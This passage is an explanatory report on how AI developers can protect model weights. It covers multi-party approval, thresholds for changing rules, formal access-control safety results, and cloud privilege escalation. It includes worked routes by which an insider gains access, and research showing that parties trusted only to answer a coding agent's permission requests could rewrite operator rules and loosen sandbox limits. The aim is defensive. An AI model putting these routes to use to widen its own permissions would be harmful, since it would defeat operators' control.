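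NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems of low, moderate and high importance. The baselines include basic limits on who can change a system, but even the high baseline includes none of the three dual-authorization controls. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it meets the high baseline while allowing one administrator to change an approval threshold.

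### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) proposed five security levels for AI developers, based on the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 adds the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 adds their highest-priority operations.

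Since level 3 covers insiders, a developer that claims to have reached it should be able to explain what would happen if an administrator edited the access rules. The levels are useful for questioning a company in this way, but a claim to have reached one is less informative on its own, because it doesn't specify how many people must approve a rule change or whether an executive could overrule them.

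Developers now use the scale in their own policies. For the most serious capabilities, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" (level 4). It has a separate recommendation about malicious insiders and chief executives, which suggests that it doesn't consider protection against outside attackers enough.

### The EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Signatories must set a security goal that takes insider threats into account, authorise only the people and software that need access to the model weights, and audit that access at least every six months. An audit might uncover an unjustified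 permission, but it doesn't require a second person to approve permissions before they are granted.

The Code has clearer requirements for changes to a developer's safety framework. Signatories must keep a log of what they changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it. They must also assess the framework regularly. OpenAI has committed to doing so at least every 12 months and, if it finds that it has failed to follow the Code, to drawing up a plan to fix the failure.

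California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, including by people inside the company. The developer chooses the method, and the law doesn't set an approval threshold for reading weights or changing access rules.

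SB 53 requires a developer that makes a material change to its published framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI's 30-day promise matches this legal minimum, while Anthropic's promise to publish by the effective date goes further. Neither the law nor the Code gives an outside body the right to veto an amendment.

The duty to comply gives a developer's written commitments some legal force. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI dropped multi-party approval for weights, the state could argue that the company had broken its own framework, although OpenAI might reply that it had offered such approval only as an example. A case would be harder to bring if one administrator lowered the approval threshold for an afternoon,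 because OpenAI has never published the threshold or said who may change it.

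## What can be proved about systems whose users can change permissions

A developer's access rules show who can read the model weights today, but not who could gain access later through a series of permitted rule changes. Computer scientists have studied since the 1970s whether a program can predict this, and the answer depends on how much freedom a system gives people to change permissions.

### The access matrix and the safety question

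Researchers often describe permissions with an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each subject (a person or program that can act) and a column for each object (anything a subject might use, including other subjects). Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A small part of the hypothetical developer's matrix might look like this:

| | Model weights | Approval file |
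|---|---|---|
| Researcher | read | none |
| Administrator | none | edit |

The safety question is whether the permitted changes to the table can ever put a right in a cell that doesn't contain it now. One example is whether "read" can ever appear in the administrator's cell for the weights.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) made this question precise in *Protection in Operating Systems*. Their model has fixed lists of rights and commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a short series of operations. The six possible operations are entering a right in a cell, deleting a right from a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. For example, one command lets a file's owner share it. If Sam has the "own" right over a file, the command enters "read" in Joe's cell for that file.

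A command "leaks" a right when it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. Ordinary sharing is therefore also a leak. Whether a leak is harmful depends on who could cause it.

### Why no program can always answer

Commands in this model have no loops and can't test whether a right is absent. Even so, Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every system. They did this by showing that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

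The imitation uses one subject for each tape cell the machine has visited. Each subject "owns" the next one, which keeps them in order. If a cell contains the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. The subject for the machine's current cell also has a right named after the machine's current state.

Each command carries out one kind of move. Suppose the machine is in state q, reads X, writes Y, moves left and enters state p. The matching command checks for q and X in the current subject's cell, replaces them with Y, and adds p to the cell of the subject to the left. If the machine moves past the last subject, another command creates a new one. At most one command can apply at any time, so the commands reproduce the machine's moves exactly.

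The right named after the machine's final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state. No program can predict this for every Turing machine, so no program can answer the safety question for every access matrix. According to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, the question remains undecidable even when deletions are forbidden and the matrix can only grow.

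Harrison and colleagues stressed that the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe. They also found that a program can always decide whether a system is safe if each of the system's commands performs only one operation. In such systems a command can't both create an object and give someone rights over it, which rules out the Turing machine construction. This restriction also rules out most practical systems, since even creating a file normally gives its creator rights over the file.

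Another restriction is to forbid the creation of new subjects and objects. The matrix then has a finite number of possible states, so a program could in principle check them all. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. In the worst case, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

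Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof for single-operation systems. The proof ignored deletions, but under the original paper's definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak. They corrected the proof, and the result stands. They also argued that it makes more sense to ask whether someone can gain a right they lacked at the start. An analyst who proves a system "safe" under one definition may not have proved it safe under the other.

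### The take-grant model

Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, took a different approach, fixing the rules for passing on rights in advance instead of allowing any set of commands. Their take-grant model represents permissions as a network of nodes joined by arrows, with each arrow labelled with rights. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules:

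- Take: if Ana has the "take" right over a node, she can copy any right that the node has.
- Grant: if Ana has the "grant" right over a node, she can give it any right that she has.
- Create: Ana can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- Remove: Ana can give up rights that she has.

Suppose Ana has the grant right over Ben, and Ben can read the model weights. Neither has any other rights. It looks as though rights can pass only from Ana to Ben, since Ben has no right to give Ana anything. But Snyder's paper illustrates the rules with a sequence that, adapted to this case, gets Ana access in four steps:

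1. Ana creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Ana gives Ben the grant right over the folder.
3. Ben gives the folder the right to read the weights.
4. Ana takes that right from the folder.

The network now has four nodes: Ana, Ben, the folder and the weights. A folder that has a right works much like a file containing a password, such as the spreadsheet in the Rhyne case.

A program can determine whether Ana can get a right without searching for the steps that would give it to her. If every node except the target can act, she can get the right whenever someone has it and a chain of take or grant arrows connects that person to her, whichever way the arrows point. Their direction does matter if the chain passes through files, which can't act. For example, two people can't pass rights to each other through a file if both can only take rights from it.

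Checking for such a chain takes linear time, so doubling the size of the network roughly doubles the work. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) notes that this holds even if people can create any number of new objects. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (Garrison, Lee and Hinrichs, 2013) concludes that the most capable access control system isn't always the best choice, because a more limited one can be easier to analyse.

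Ana needed Ben's help. Snyder also worked out when someone can "steal" a right, meaning get it without any original holder granting it. To steal Ben's right to read the weights, Ana would need to obtain the take right over Ben. Nobody has that right in this example, so theft is impossible.

Snyder's method also finds the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to spread, which is two in this case. A developer whose rules supposedly require three people to agree could use that number to check whether they do. If an analysis found a route that needed only two, the real threshold would be two. However, the method counts accounts, and one person might control several.

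### Separating the use of a role from its assignment

*The ARBAC97 Model for Role-Based Administration of Roles* (Sandhu, Bhamidipati and Munawer, 1999) proposed a way to control who may assign roles. It separates administrative roles from ordinary ones, so an administrator can assign a role without being able to use its permissions.

Each assignment rule specifies an administrative role, a condition the user must already meet, and the roles the administrator may then assign. In the paper's example, Alice is the security officer for an engineering project. She can make Bob an engineer on the project because he already belongs to the engineering department, but she can't make him the project lead. She can't give Charlie any project role, because he isn't in the department. Separate rules cover removing people from roles.

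This limits what Alice can do, but someone still has to decide who holds her administrative role. Sandhu and colleagues considered adding a second level of administrators to manage the first, then a third, and so on. They thought this unnecessary and put the chief security officer in charge of all administrative roles, so the model restricts that officer much less than it restricts Alice.

Large organisations have good reasons to let several administrators assign roles. Li and Tripunitara's *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control* cites a system at Dresdner Bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, far too many for one security officer to manage. But this delegation makes it hard to see what the administrators could do together.

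*Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a bank where nobody may be both a cashier and a loan officer. A different administrator manages each of the two jobs, and a third manages basic employee status. To turn a loan officer into a cashier, one administrator must remove the old role before another can assign the new one. The bank wants to ensure that no single administrator can move someone between jobs, and an analysis can confirm that none can, for every possible sequence of assignments and removals.

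Jha and colleagues found that deciding whether a user can reach a given role is, in general, PSPACE-complete. Conditions may require a user to have some roles and lack others, so removing a role can make someone eligible for a more powerful one. With only 40 roles, a user could have more than a trillion combinations. In *Policy analysis for Administrative Role-Based Access Control* (2011), Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues proved the same result and connected the problem to planning in AI, where a program searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal.

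These results describe the worst case, and simpler rules can be much easier to analyse. Jha and colleagues identified two restricted versions of the problem that a program can solve efficiently, and the scheme in Oracle's database software fits one of them. Commercial policy checkers also keep the work manageable by analysing narrower questions.

Many analyses of ARBAC97 rely on its separation of administrative and ordinary roles. Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato point out in *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* that without this separation, the only known method of analysis had been to track every user, which produced too many states for a practical tool. Developers using the cloud services described earlier face this problem because an ordinary role in those services can include the right to edit permissions.

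### Why the analysis has to trust someone

If the hypothetical developer asked whether anyone could ever gain access to the weights, the answer would almost certainly be yes, because the chief security officer could grant it. To get a more useful answer, the analyst has to name some people as trusted and ask what everyone else could do without their help.

Harrison and colleagues recommended deleting "reliable" subjects from the matrix before testing it. Li and Tripunitara define trusted users as people who have the authority to break the system's security but whom the organisation trusts not to. Jha and colleagues explicitly include the list of trusted people in the question, so an analyst can change the list and rerun the analysis.

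Developers would probably get the most use from the theory by varying who is on the trusted list. If the list includes the administrator who can edit the three-approval requirement, the weights might appear safe. If it leaves that administrator out, the analysis would show that the requirement could be cut to one. Repeating the test for each administrator and executive would show whose honesty the system depends on, but not whether any of them is honest.

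### Changes from people who are trusted only to answer

Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code, have raised a newer version of this problem. The person running an agent, the operator, writes rules for what it may do. When the rules don't settle a request, the agent asks for permission, and the operator can let a security plugin, a remote service or a phone app answer. In *When Answering Is Administering*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a party trusted only to answer such requests could also rewrite the operator's rules.

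They then asked which rule changes a system could safely accept from such a party. They required that anything the operator's original rules denied stay denied after any sequence of changes.

Suppose a system doesn't record who wrote each rule. Fei and colleagues proved that such a system is safe if and only if every rule change it accepts keeps everything denied that was denied before.

Rejecting every change that removes a denial is enough to preserve the original denials. If the system doesn't record who wrote each denial, it can't safely allow any exceptions, because any denial might be the operator's rather than one a plugin added yesterday.

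The drawback is that a plugin can't undo even its own restrictions. Fei and colleagues proved that if a system records who wrote each rule, it can let each party lift its own restrictions while protecting everyone else's. The simplest method is to let a party delete or replace only the rules that carry its own label. If two plugins share a label, the system can't protect one from the other.

Checking that each change, taken alone, leaves an action denied isn't enough. A plugin could add a copy of the operator's denial and delete the original, and the action would still be denied. The plugin could then delete its own copy. A system that checks whose rule each change removes would stop the plugin from deleting the operator's original.

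These results assume that the system accounts for everything its rules control. The same rules may govern both the permission check and a sandbox, which limits what approved programs can reach, so a change that looks harmless when only the permission check is considered may loosen the sandbox. Fei and colleagues tested this in 20,000 random runs on a model of Claude Code's settings. The operator lost a sandbox restriction in more than a third of the runs with a filter that refused only changes to denials, and in none with the filters that followed the theorems.

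The theory also correctly predicted how 13 permission designs in ten agent systems would behave. Each prediction was based on what an outside party could change, how the system combined conflicting rules, and whether it recorded who wrote each rule. Five designs kept the operator's restrictions and seven didn't. In the remaining one, the permission check held but the sandbox didn't.

The way Google's Gemini CLI handles extensions was one of the safe designs. The CLI accepts only those extension rules that tighten permissions, labels each rule with the extension's name, and removes exactly those rules when the extension stops.

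The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers recorded only five of the predictions before running the systems. For four other designs, they checked the source code or a model of the policy without running the software. Still, the five advance predictions included both safe and unsafe designs, so the theory did not predict failure every time.

The first theorem suggests that a developer protecting model weights could let a program automatically accept a change from three required approvals to five, but would have to send a change from three to one to someone with the authority to loosen the rule. Policy as code already provides much of the authorship record that the second theorem requires. That record is only as reliable as the logins it is based on, and the people it describes must not be able to alter it.

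### What the proofs assume

All of these proofs apply to a model of the system, and that model must include every way of changing permissions. If an administrator can edit the live settings through a route that the model omits, the conclusion may be false. Fei and colleagues explicitly assume that every change passes through their filter.

The models also differ in their definitions of harm. Keeping every denial in place does not prevent a lockout. Terry Childs shut his colleagues out of San Francisco's network by adding restrictions and removing none, so a check based on the first theorem would not have flagged his changes. An analyst can also use Li and Tripunitara's method to check whether the right people will always keep their access, but has to think to include that check.

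Information can also spread without any change in permissions. In Bishop's example, someone shows a document to a person who has no right to read it. Similarly, a researcher with legitimate access to the weights could copy them for a colleague who lacks access. Bishop used separate rules to trace these flows.

A proof also takes the starting rules and labels as given. If the weights carry the wrong label, even a correct proof about "restricted" files won't cover them. John McLean used a hypothetical system, System Z, to show that a system can meet a formal definition of security while relabelling everything.

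A developer sometimes needs to loosen a rule. For example, a new researcher may need to read the model weights, and someone will have to remove the rule that denies them access. A program can recognise that this change loosens the rules and identify who has the authority to make it, but a person still has to decide whether the researcher should have access.

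## Whether changing a rule should need more approval than using it

If people decide whether to loosen a rule, the developer must choose how many of them have to agree. Suppose reading the model weights takes *k* approvals and changing that requirement takes *j*. Someone trying to get the weights improperly can win over either *k* approvers or *j* people who can change the rule, and will choose whichever is easier, so the weights are only as safe as the weaker requirement. At the hypothetical developer, *k* is three and *j* is one, so requiring three approvals to read the weights adds little protection.

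In 2000, a California school bond needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition (Barbera and Jackson 2000, *Choosing How to Choose*). Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55% that year and passed with 53.4%, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

### Working the numbers

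Suppose the developer has ten approvers and eight administrators, and each has an independent 1% chance of misusing their position. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten, so the chance that exactly three approvers misuse their positions is 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷, or about 0.011%. The chance that more than three do adds almost nothing. The same method gives the other rows.

| People who must misuse their position | Chance |
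|---|---|
| At least 3 of 10 approvers | 0.011% |
| At least 1 of 8 administrators | 7.7% |
| At least 2 of 8 administrators | 0.27% |
| At least 4 of 10 people | 0.0002% |

A single bad administrator is about 680 times more likely than three bad approvers. In the original example, the administrator also needed one friendly approver, which cuts the chance to about 0.7%, still 65 times the chance of three bad approvers. NIST's dual authorisation would require two administrators, but changing a rule would still be less secure than using it.

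Requiring four of ten people to approve a rule change makes it the harder route instead of the easier one, and nearly all the remaining risk then comes from the people who approve access. If separate groups of ten handle access and rule changes, and both need three approvals, the total risk is about 0.023%. Requiring four approvals for rule changes lowers it to about 0.012%. Requiring more than four gains very little, because the total cannot fall below 0.011%.

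The arithmetic strongly supports making *j* about as demanding as *k*, but only weakly supports making it much more demanding. The better argument for extra approvals is the damage a rule change can do. Approval to read the weights gives one person access to one asset for a limited time, but a rule change can open every restricted asset to many people until somebody reverses it. Some constitutions and blockchain projects require larger votes for more fundamental changes on similar reasoning. This argument is stronger for an edit covering all restricted buckets than for one that adds a researcher to a single project.

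The 1% is an invented figure, and it needs a time period. In *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* (Stanford News, 2017), the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that insider threats can be unlikely on any given day but likely over time. If 1% is the risk per person per year, the chance that at least one of eight administrators becomes an insider threat within ten years is about 55%.

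### When approvers aren't independent

These figures also assume that approvers decide independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the chief executive wants the weights and presses all ten approvers to agree. If they all obey, the risk that the executive gets the weights is 1% whether the threshold is three, four or ten. If each has an even chance of refusing, the risk is about 0.95% with a threshold of three and 0.83% with a threshold of four. If each has a four in five chance of refusing, it is 0.32% and 0.12%. Raising the threshold helps much more when staff are already inclined to refuse.

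Requiring the consent of one approver whom the executive can't dismiss would reduce the risk more. If there is a 1% chance that this person consents, the risk falls from 1% to 0.01%, even if all ten employees obey.

Fraud records give some reason to worry about senior people in particular. In *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, owners and executives committed 16% of the cases in the United States and Canada. Their frauds caused a median loss of $528,000, compared with $50,000 for those by ordinary employees. The survey covers only completed investigations, so it can't show how likely an executive is to commit fraud.

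Outsiders can put pressure on approvers too. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to work together to open the vault. Thieves kidnapped both managers' families, forced the managers to help and took £26 million. Requiring a third manager would have made the robbery harder to arrange, but the thieves could have kidnapped that manager's family as well.

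### How extra checkers can weaken each other

Adding people can also create new risks. Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that each new guard at a nuclear site might be working for the attackers. Similarly, extra engines make an aircraft less likely to lose all power but more likely to be destroyed by a fire in one engine. For approvers, the danger comes from enlarging the group without raising the approval threshold. With 20 approvers instead of ten, the chance that at least three are bad rises almost ninefold, to 0.10%.

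Sagan's other two concerns were that people take less care when they expect others to check, which he called social shirking, and that they take more risks when they feel protected. An administrator might submit a careless rule change because four people will review it, and each reviewer might only skim it because they expect the other three to read it closely.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical illustration of shirking. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. If reviewers behaved the same way and one objection were enough to stop a bad change, two reviewers would stop 84% of bad changes, three would stop 83%, and five would stop only 56%.

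Bunn showed that the result depends heavily on the assumed effect of each added reviewer. If each one instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, five reviewers would stop about 92%. He noted that no public data showed which curve was right, but he thought the multiplying version more plausible because experienced organisations use large guard forces.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), a later simulation study, found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, the infiltrator and shirking, but it doesn't settle the matter because its model was built largely from Sagan's own hypotheses. Real examples are suggestive at best. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, a fault that more than 100 reviewers had missed. Norman suspects that the number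 of reviewers was part of the reason they missed it, but one crash can't show whether ten reviewers would have done better.

A developer can reduce shirking without knowing the exact curve. It can hide each approver's vote from the others until all have voted. It can also make one approver responsible for checking who gains access and another for checking which assets the change affects.

### The case against a higher threshold

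Honest administrators sometimes need to loosen a rule quickly. Suppose a mistyped access rule stops the company's servers from loading a model at two in the morning, and each of the ten approvers has an even chance of being reachable. The administrator will be unable to reach enough approvers about 5% of the time if the change needs three approvals, and about 17% of the time if it needs four. The extra approval roughly triples the chance of a longer outage, and the same delay would hold up an urgent security fix.

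High thresholds also give small groups a veto. If a change needs four of ten votes, it takes seven people to block it. If it needs nine, two can block it, and they could use that power to bargain for something else. A mistaken rule may then survive because a few people benefit from it.

Barbera and Jackson call a pair of voting rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing that rule, "self-stable" if no group large enough to change the ordinary rule would want to. Majority voting on ordinary decisions, with unanimity needed to change it, is always self-stable because at least one voter will object to any change. They are careful not to claim that stable rules are good ones.

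Using a single threshold for everything can cause the opposite problem. In one of their examples, five voters prefer thresholds of two, two, two, three and four. When the threshold is three, the three voters who prefer two can lower it. When it is two, the other two can raise it again. Approvers who disagree in good faith about how strict to be could keep raising and lowering their threshold in the same way.

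Losing approvers can make a rule impossible to change. Foundries.io's *Offline Factory TUF Keys*, a manual for companies that send software updates to their devices, warns customers never to lose the file holding their most important signing keys. Without it, they can't change any of the keys again, and they can't update their devices after the current authorisation expires.

The most serious objection is that strict rules can make security worse. Norman argues that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that stops them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Bunn and Sagan report that managers often tell staff to bend security rules to meet a deadline, and that people tend to ignore rules they find senseless. A researcher who has to wait three days for each approval might keep a private copy of the weights on a less secure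 machine, where using them needs no approval.

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. AWS advises customers to set the threshold below the total number of approvers, so that one absence can't block approval. Its approval product can also run test votes, and *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends one every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond. These tests help with absences, but not with approvers who refuse for bad reasons or staff who avoid the system.

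### Making rules easy to tighten and hard to loosen

A developer could let one administrator tighten a rule immediately but require four people to loosen it. If someone steals an employee's login at night, the administrator on call could cut off that login's access without waking anyone. Fei and colleagues' proofs support this design.

However, some restrictions are harmful. This design would have helped Terry Childs, who could have locked out his colleagues by himself, while they would have needed four people to undo it. Removing the security team's permission to read the logs is also technically a restriction, but it would make later misconduct harder to find.

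Restrictions would also pile up, because one person could add them but four would have to agree to remove them. Bunn and Sagan quote an estimate that at least 30% of the security rules in any large organisation are pointless or counterproductive. Even if the true share is much lower, this imbalance would increase it, and staff would be more tempted to work around the rules.

Two limits would deal with most of this. New restrictions could lapse after a week unless the larger group confirmed them, and no single person would be allowed to remove auditors' access or leave too few approvers to meet the threshold. The developer could still respond quickly to a stolen login.

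### Separate groups for access and rule changes

If one group approves access requests and another approves rule changes, the people who handle daily requests can't lower their own approval threshold. The group that handles rule changes would also see fewer requests, so it should have more time for each one. The developer could choose that group's members for their ability to judge a change to the system, while access approvers would need to know which researchers need which models.

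This separation achieves little if both groups report to the same executive. A small security team may also not have enough qualified staff for two groups. The groups can share members if rule changes require enough approvals, but the developer should then count how many distinct people an attacker would need. If two groups each require three approvals and share three members, those three people can control both groups.

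### An emergency path that expires

To avoid long outages, a developer could allow a temporary rule change with fewer approvals. The system would record the change, alert all the approvers and restore the old rule after, say, four hours.

The emergency path gives an attacker another route, and the attacker can choose whichever route is weaker. If any two of ten people can use the emergency path, the chance that at least two are bad is 0.43%, about 37 times the chance that at least three are. The four-hour limit ends an exception that people forget to reverse, but it doesn't help if someone can copy the weights in less time. An attacker might also cause an outage to justify using the emergency path.

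Regular exceptions are especially dangerous because insiders learn to expect them. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff leaving the hallway that led to a vault had to pass through two radiation monitors. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive monitor, so the staff switched it off, and an insider could plan a theft for that day.

The emergency path is therefore safest when it covers only actions that the company can reverse. Two people might restore yesterday's settings or restart a service, but giving a new person permission to copy the weights would still need the full number of approvals. Fixing an outage is unlikely to require a new copy of the weights outside the company's protected systems. If staff use the emergency path every week, the ordinary process is probably too slow, and the developer should speed it up.

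### Who may change the threshold for changing thresholds

If rule changes need four approvals, someone must also have the right to change that requirement. If one administrator can do so alone, one person's approval is again enough. Requiring five approvals to change the four-approval requirement only raises the same question about the new requirement. Barbera and Jackson trace this problem in constitutional design to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who raised it in 1962 and then largely avoided it.

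One way to end the regress of rules about changing rules is to put a trusted person at the top, as Sandhu and colleagues did with their chief security officer, but that makes the system depend on one person. Another is to make the rule apply to itself, so that changing a four-approval requirement also takes four approvals. AWS's approval teams work roughly like this, but AWS lets an administrator set each team's first threshold and invite its first approvers.

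The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, applies the same idea using digital signatures. A user's computer accepts an update only if it traces back to keys the computer trusts. A "root" file lists those keys and the number that must sign for each role, including the root role itself. The keys that sign the daily list of updates can't be used to change the root file, and under the specification, publishers should keep the root keys offline.

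To replace the root keys or change their threshold, the publisher issues a new root file. The user's computer then goes through these steps:

1. It starts with the root file it already trusts and downloads the next version.
2. It checks that enough keys from the old file have signed the new one to meet the old threshold.
3. It checks that enough keys from the new file have signed it to meet the new threshold, counting each key only once.
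4. It checks that the version number has gone up by exactly one, so that nobody can substitute an older file.
5. It adopts the new file and repeats the process until it finds no newer version, then checks that the latest one hasn't expired.

For example, if the old threshold is two and the new one is three, the new file needs at least two signatures from the old keys and three from the new ones. A key that appears in both files can count toward both totals. Signatures from the old keys show that the current keyholders agree to the change. Signatures from the new keys show that enough incoming keyholders have working keys, so the publisher can't accidentally set a threshold that nobody can meet.

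If the hypothetical developer used this method, lowering the threshold from three to one would take three of the current approvers, and raising it from three to five would take five people. Tightening the rule would therefore need more agreement than loosening it, which protects better against a lockout than making rules easy to tighten does.

Users must still trust the first root file, which the publisher has to deliver by some other secure route, usually with the software itself. An attacker who steals enough root keys to meet the threshold can sign a valid replacement file, and the specification warns that recovering safely is "nearly impossible". It also lets the publisher set the thresholds and even use a single key for everything, though it calls that insecure.

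Signature checks would also be harder for an AI developer to enforce than for a software publisher. Software updates are checked on users' computers, which the publisher's administrators don't normally control. At an AI company, the administrators whose changes need approval may also run the server that checks the signatures, and anyone who can replace the software on that server can skip the check.

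## How people who can edit cloud permissions can grant themselves access

Cloud identity systems have a similar weakness, which someone can exploit without replacing any software. Anyone who can edit their own permissions without an upper limit can add any other permission in the account, so they effectively have them all already. *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking* (Shevrin and Margalit, 2023) assumes that an attacker who can rewrite a policy will always choose the most permissive version.

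The right to edit permissions is sometimes limited. An administrator may control only one project's roles, or a limit set elsewhere may cap what they can grant. But people can also gain access without changing their own permissions, which is harder to prevent.

### Direct and indirect routes

A person who can edit cloud permissions can grant themselves access directly, by changing their own permissions, or indirectly, by changing a group, role or program whose permissions they can then use. Security researchers call both privilege escalation.

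Suppose Omar, an engineer at the hypothetical developer, maintains the program that backs up the model weights every night. The program has to run while the approvers are asleep, so the developer exempts it from the three-approval requirement. Omar himself isn't allowed to read the weights, but he could reach them in two ways:

```
Omar --edits--> Omar's own permissions --could include--> model weights
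  |                                                             ^
  +--edits--> backup program --runs with--> backup role --reads-+
```

If the developer takes away Omar's right to edit his own permissions, he can no longer use the upper route, but he can still use the lower one by changing what the backup program does with the weights. A list of everyone who can read the weights would include the backup role but not Omar, and the approvers would never receive a request.

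Shevrin and Margalit give an example in which an administrator can manage every role in one department except their own. A storage bucket is open only to another department's roles. But the administrator can create a more powerful role, switch to it and remove the restriction. None of the rules grants unlimited access, so a scanner that looks for obviously dangerous rules might not raise an alert.

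### From a catalogue to a graph

In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of the security company Rhino Security Labs published a catalogue of escalation methods on AWS. The company's testing tool, Pacu, looks for 21 known patterns. In the 2026 version of *TAC*, Hu, Khurshid and their colleagues searched more broadly, going through more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand to find those that can pass permissions from one entity (a user, group, role or program) to another. They sorted these into 219 templates, each naming two kinds of entity and the operations that can connect them.

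| How an entity gains permissions | Templates |
|---|---|
| Someone asks the identity system to grant them | 15 |
| Another cloud service changes them on someone's behalf | 149 |
| It joins or takes on a group or role that has them | 6 |
| It runs code inside a program that has them | 42 |
| It creates or resets the login of an entity that has them | 7 |

These numbers are counts of the kinds of route, not of how often people use them. Still, a developer that only stops staff from granting themselves permissions leaves most of the listed routes open.

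TAC, the detector built on these templates, searches for a route in four steps:

1. It draws an arrow wherever permissions could pass between two entities, and marks each arrow as on or off.
2. It copies permissions along the "on" arrows until nothing changes, which gives everyone's current permissions.
3. It takes one untrusted entity, such as Omar, and finds the "off" arrows that this entity's permissions could switch on.
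4. It switches them on and copies permissions again, looking for a series of changes that gives the entity the target permission.

In Omar's case, the arrow from the backup program to Omar is initially off, and his right to edit the program switches it on. The method resembles the take-grant model but uses real AWS operations instead of the four abstract rules.

Hu and Khurshid compared TAC with the free tools Pacu, PMapper and Cloudsplaining. The table gives the share of cases in which each tool missed the escalation.

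| Test set | TAC | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic set-ups | 0% | 12% | 20% | 26% |
| 31 public exercises | 0% | 29% | 32% | 39% |
| 2 real company set-ups | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

TAC's perfect score is less impressive because the team that wrote the templates also built the largest test set. An AI model generated the synthetic set-ups from AWS documentation and published attack techniques, and the researchers checked each one by hand. All 533 cases contain an escalation, so the tests can't measure how often a tool wrongly flags a safe set-up. Hu and Khurshid argue that false alarms are impossible because each tool reports only a concrete series of permitted steps, but that holds only if the tool models AWS correctly.

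The synthetic set-ups are also simpler than the real ones, with roughly two-thirds as many entities on average and about one-fifteenth as many connections. Two real cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that the older tools perform poorly on long routes, since both cases contained a route of at least five steps.

### Routes in working systems

Shevrin and Margalit tested their own detector on a large financial institution's cloud set-up of about 100 accounts before the set-up went live. The institution's security team made 141 requests, each to find out who could reach a particular target, and the detector found at least one route for 99 of them. About 60% of the routes took a single step, and some of those belonged to people who were supposed to have access. Shevrin and Margalit estimated that about half of the findings needed fixing.

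One mistake arose because someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing the account numbers. As a result, a rule meant to restrict a role referred to a role in the wrong account and had no effect. The problems were often easy to fix, and changing one policy usually closed most of the routes to a given target.

Ready-made software can introduce escalation routes. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 363 applications that AWS and Alibaba Cloud offer for customers to install, and found potential escalation routes in 28. Developers have confirmed the problem in 12 of these, including seven that AWS wrote itself. A search that ignored indirect routes within an account would have missed four of the 28, and one that ignored routes between accounts would have missed seven. The AWS applications all had custom access rules and more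 than ten installations, so the results don't show how common the problem is in cloud software generally.

Many programs also have dangerous permissions that they don't need. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined 789 open-source AWS applications and found that 93 had permissions useful for escalation, while only 19 needed any. Twelve could interfere with logs or alarms, and none of them needed to. The study sorted permissions by keyword, so the counts are rough. Removing unnecessary permissions would be an easy first step, but it wouldn't help with people like Omar, who need their editing rights to do their jobs.

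### Permission boundaries and conditions on administrators

Cloud providers offer several ways to limit people who need to edit permissions. One is a permission boundary, which caps what a user or role can do. Any permission granted beyond the cap has no effect.

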